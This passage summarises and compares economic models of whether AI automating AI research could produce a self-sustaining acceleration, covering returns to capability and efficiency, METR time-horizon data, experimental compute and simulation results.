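Jaffe and Sherburn add the choice of experiments to this calculation. In their data, the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points of capability, so each point makes experimental compute about 15% more productive. If AI systems direct every experiment and companies spend nothing on human researchers, the loop sustains itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the other inputs. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself for only about half of those values, and for none of them once experiments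 take up more than about 30% of spending.

Even a real acceleration could be short if AI speeds up work on only one part of the training process, a case that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If two parts each account for half the computing and AI cuts the computing for one of them to almost nothing, training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other part.

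### Capability and running costs

Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

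Each part has its own version of r. For efficiency, it is the earlier estimate of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons. The length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 193% a year. Better methods produced about 46% of that growth. Based on how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The share of research that only people can do therefore shrinks at a continuous rate of 116% a year.

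The remaining human tasks limit the whole project, so halving the human-only share would raise the maximum research output almost sixfold if AI labour were unlimited. After allowing for this effect and for the growth in staff, Tadepalli gets a capability return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

This estimate depends on just 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. These tasks determine the estimated rate at which longer time horizons automate the remaining work. Including tasks that take more than one hour lowers the capability return to about 1.4. Many research projects last for months, and these data provide little evidence about how much of the work such projects make up.

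Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in published studies.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence and the data come from the past. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress showed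 an acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Where the two calculations differ

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, as does Tadepalli. But Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps enough for progress to sustain itself while people still do much of the work, whereas Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run, as AI takes over almost all of it. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself today and become self-sustaining later.

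They also treat capability differently. Cunningham and colleagues use one measure of capability, so a large enough gain in research productivity per point of capability is sufficient, whatever its source. In Tadepalli's model, widening the range of tasks that AI can do, however much, cannot make up for slow progress in efficiency. The difference is partly one of definition, because Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency.

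Experimental compute makes a larger difference. Cunningham and colleagues include it in research effort, while Tadepalli acknowledges leaving it out. If experiments had the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill assume, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.36, and the top of its range from 2.52 to 0.84. Fewer than one simulation in 40 would then show an acceleration, unless AI systems kept finding ways to learn more from the same amount of compute. Tadepalli's ranking of uncertainties can't reflect this because experimental compute is not among the six inputs the simulations vary.
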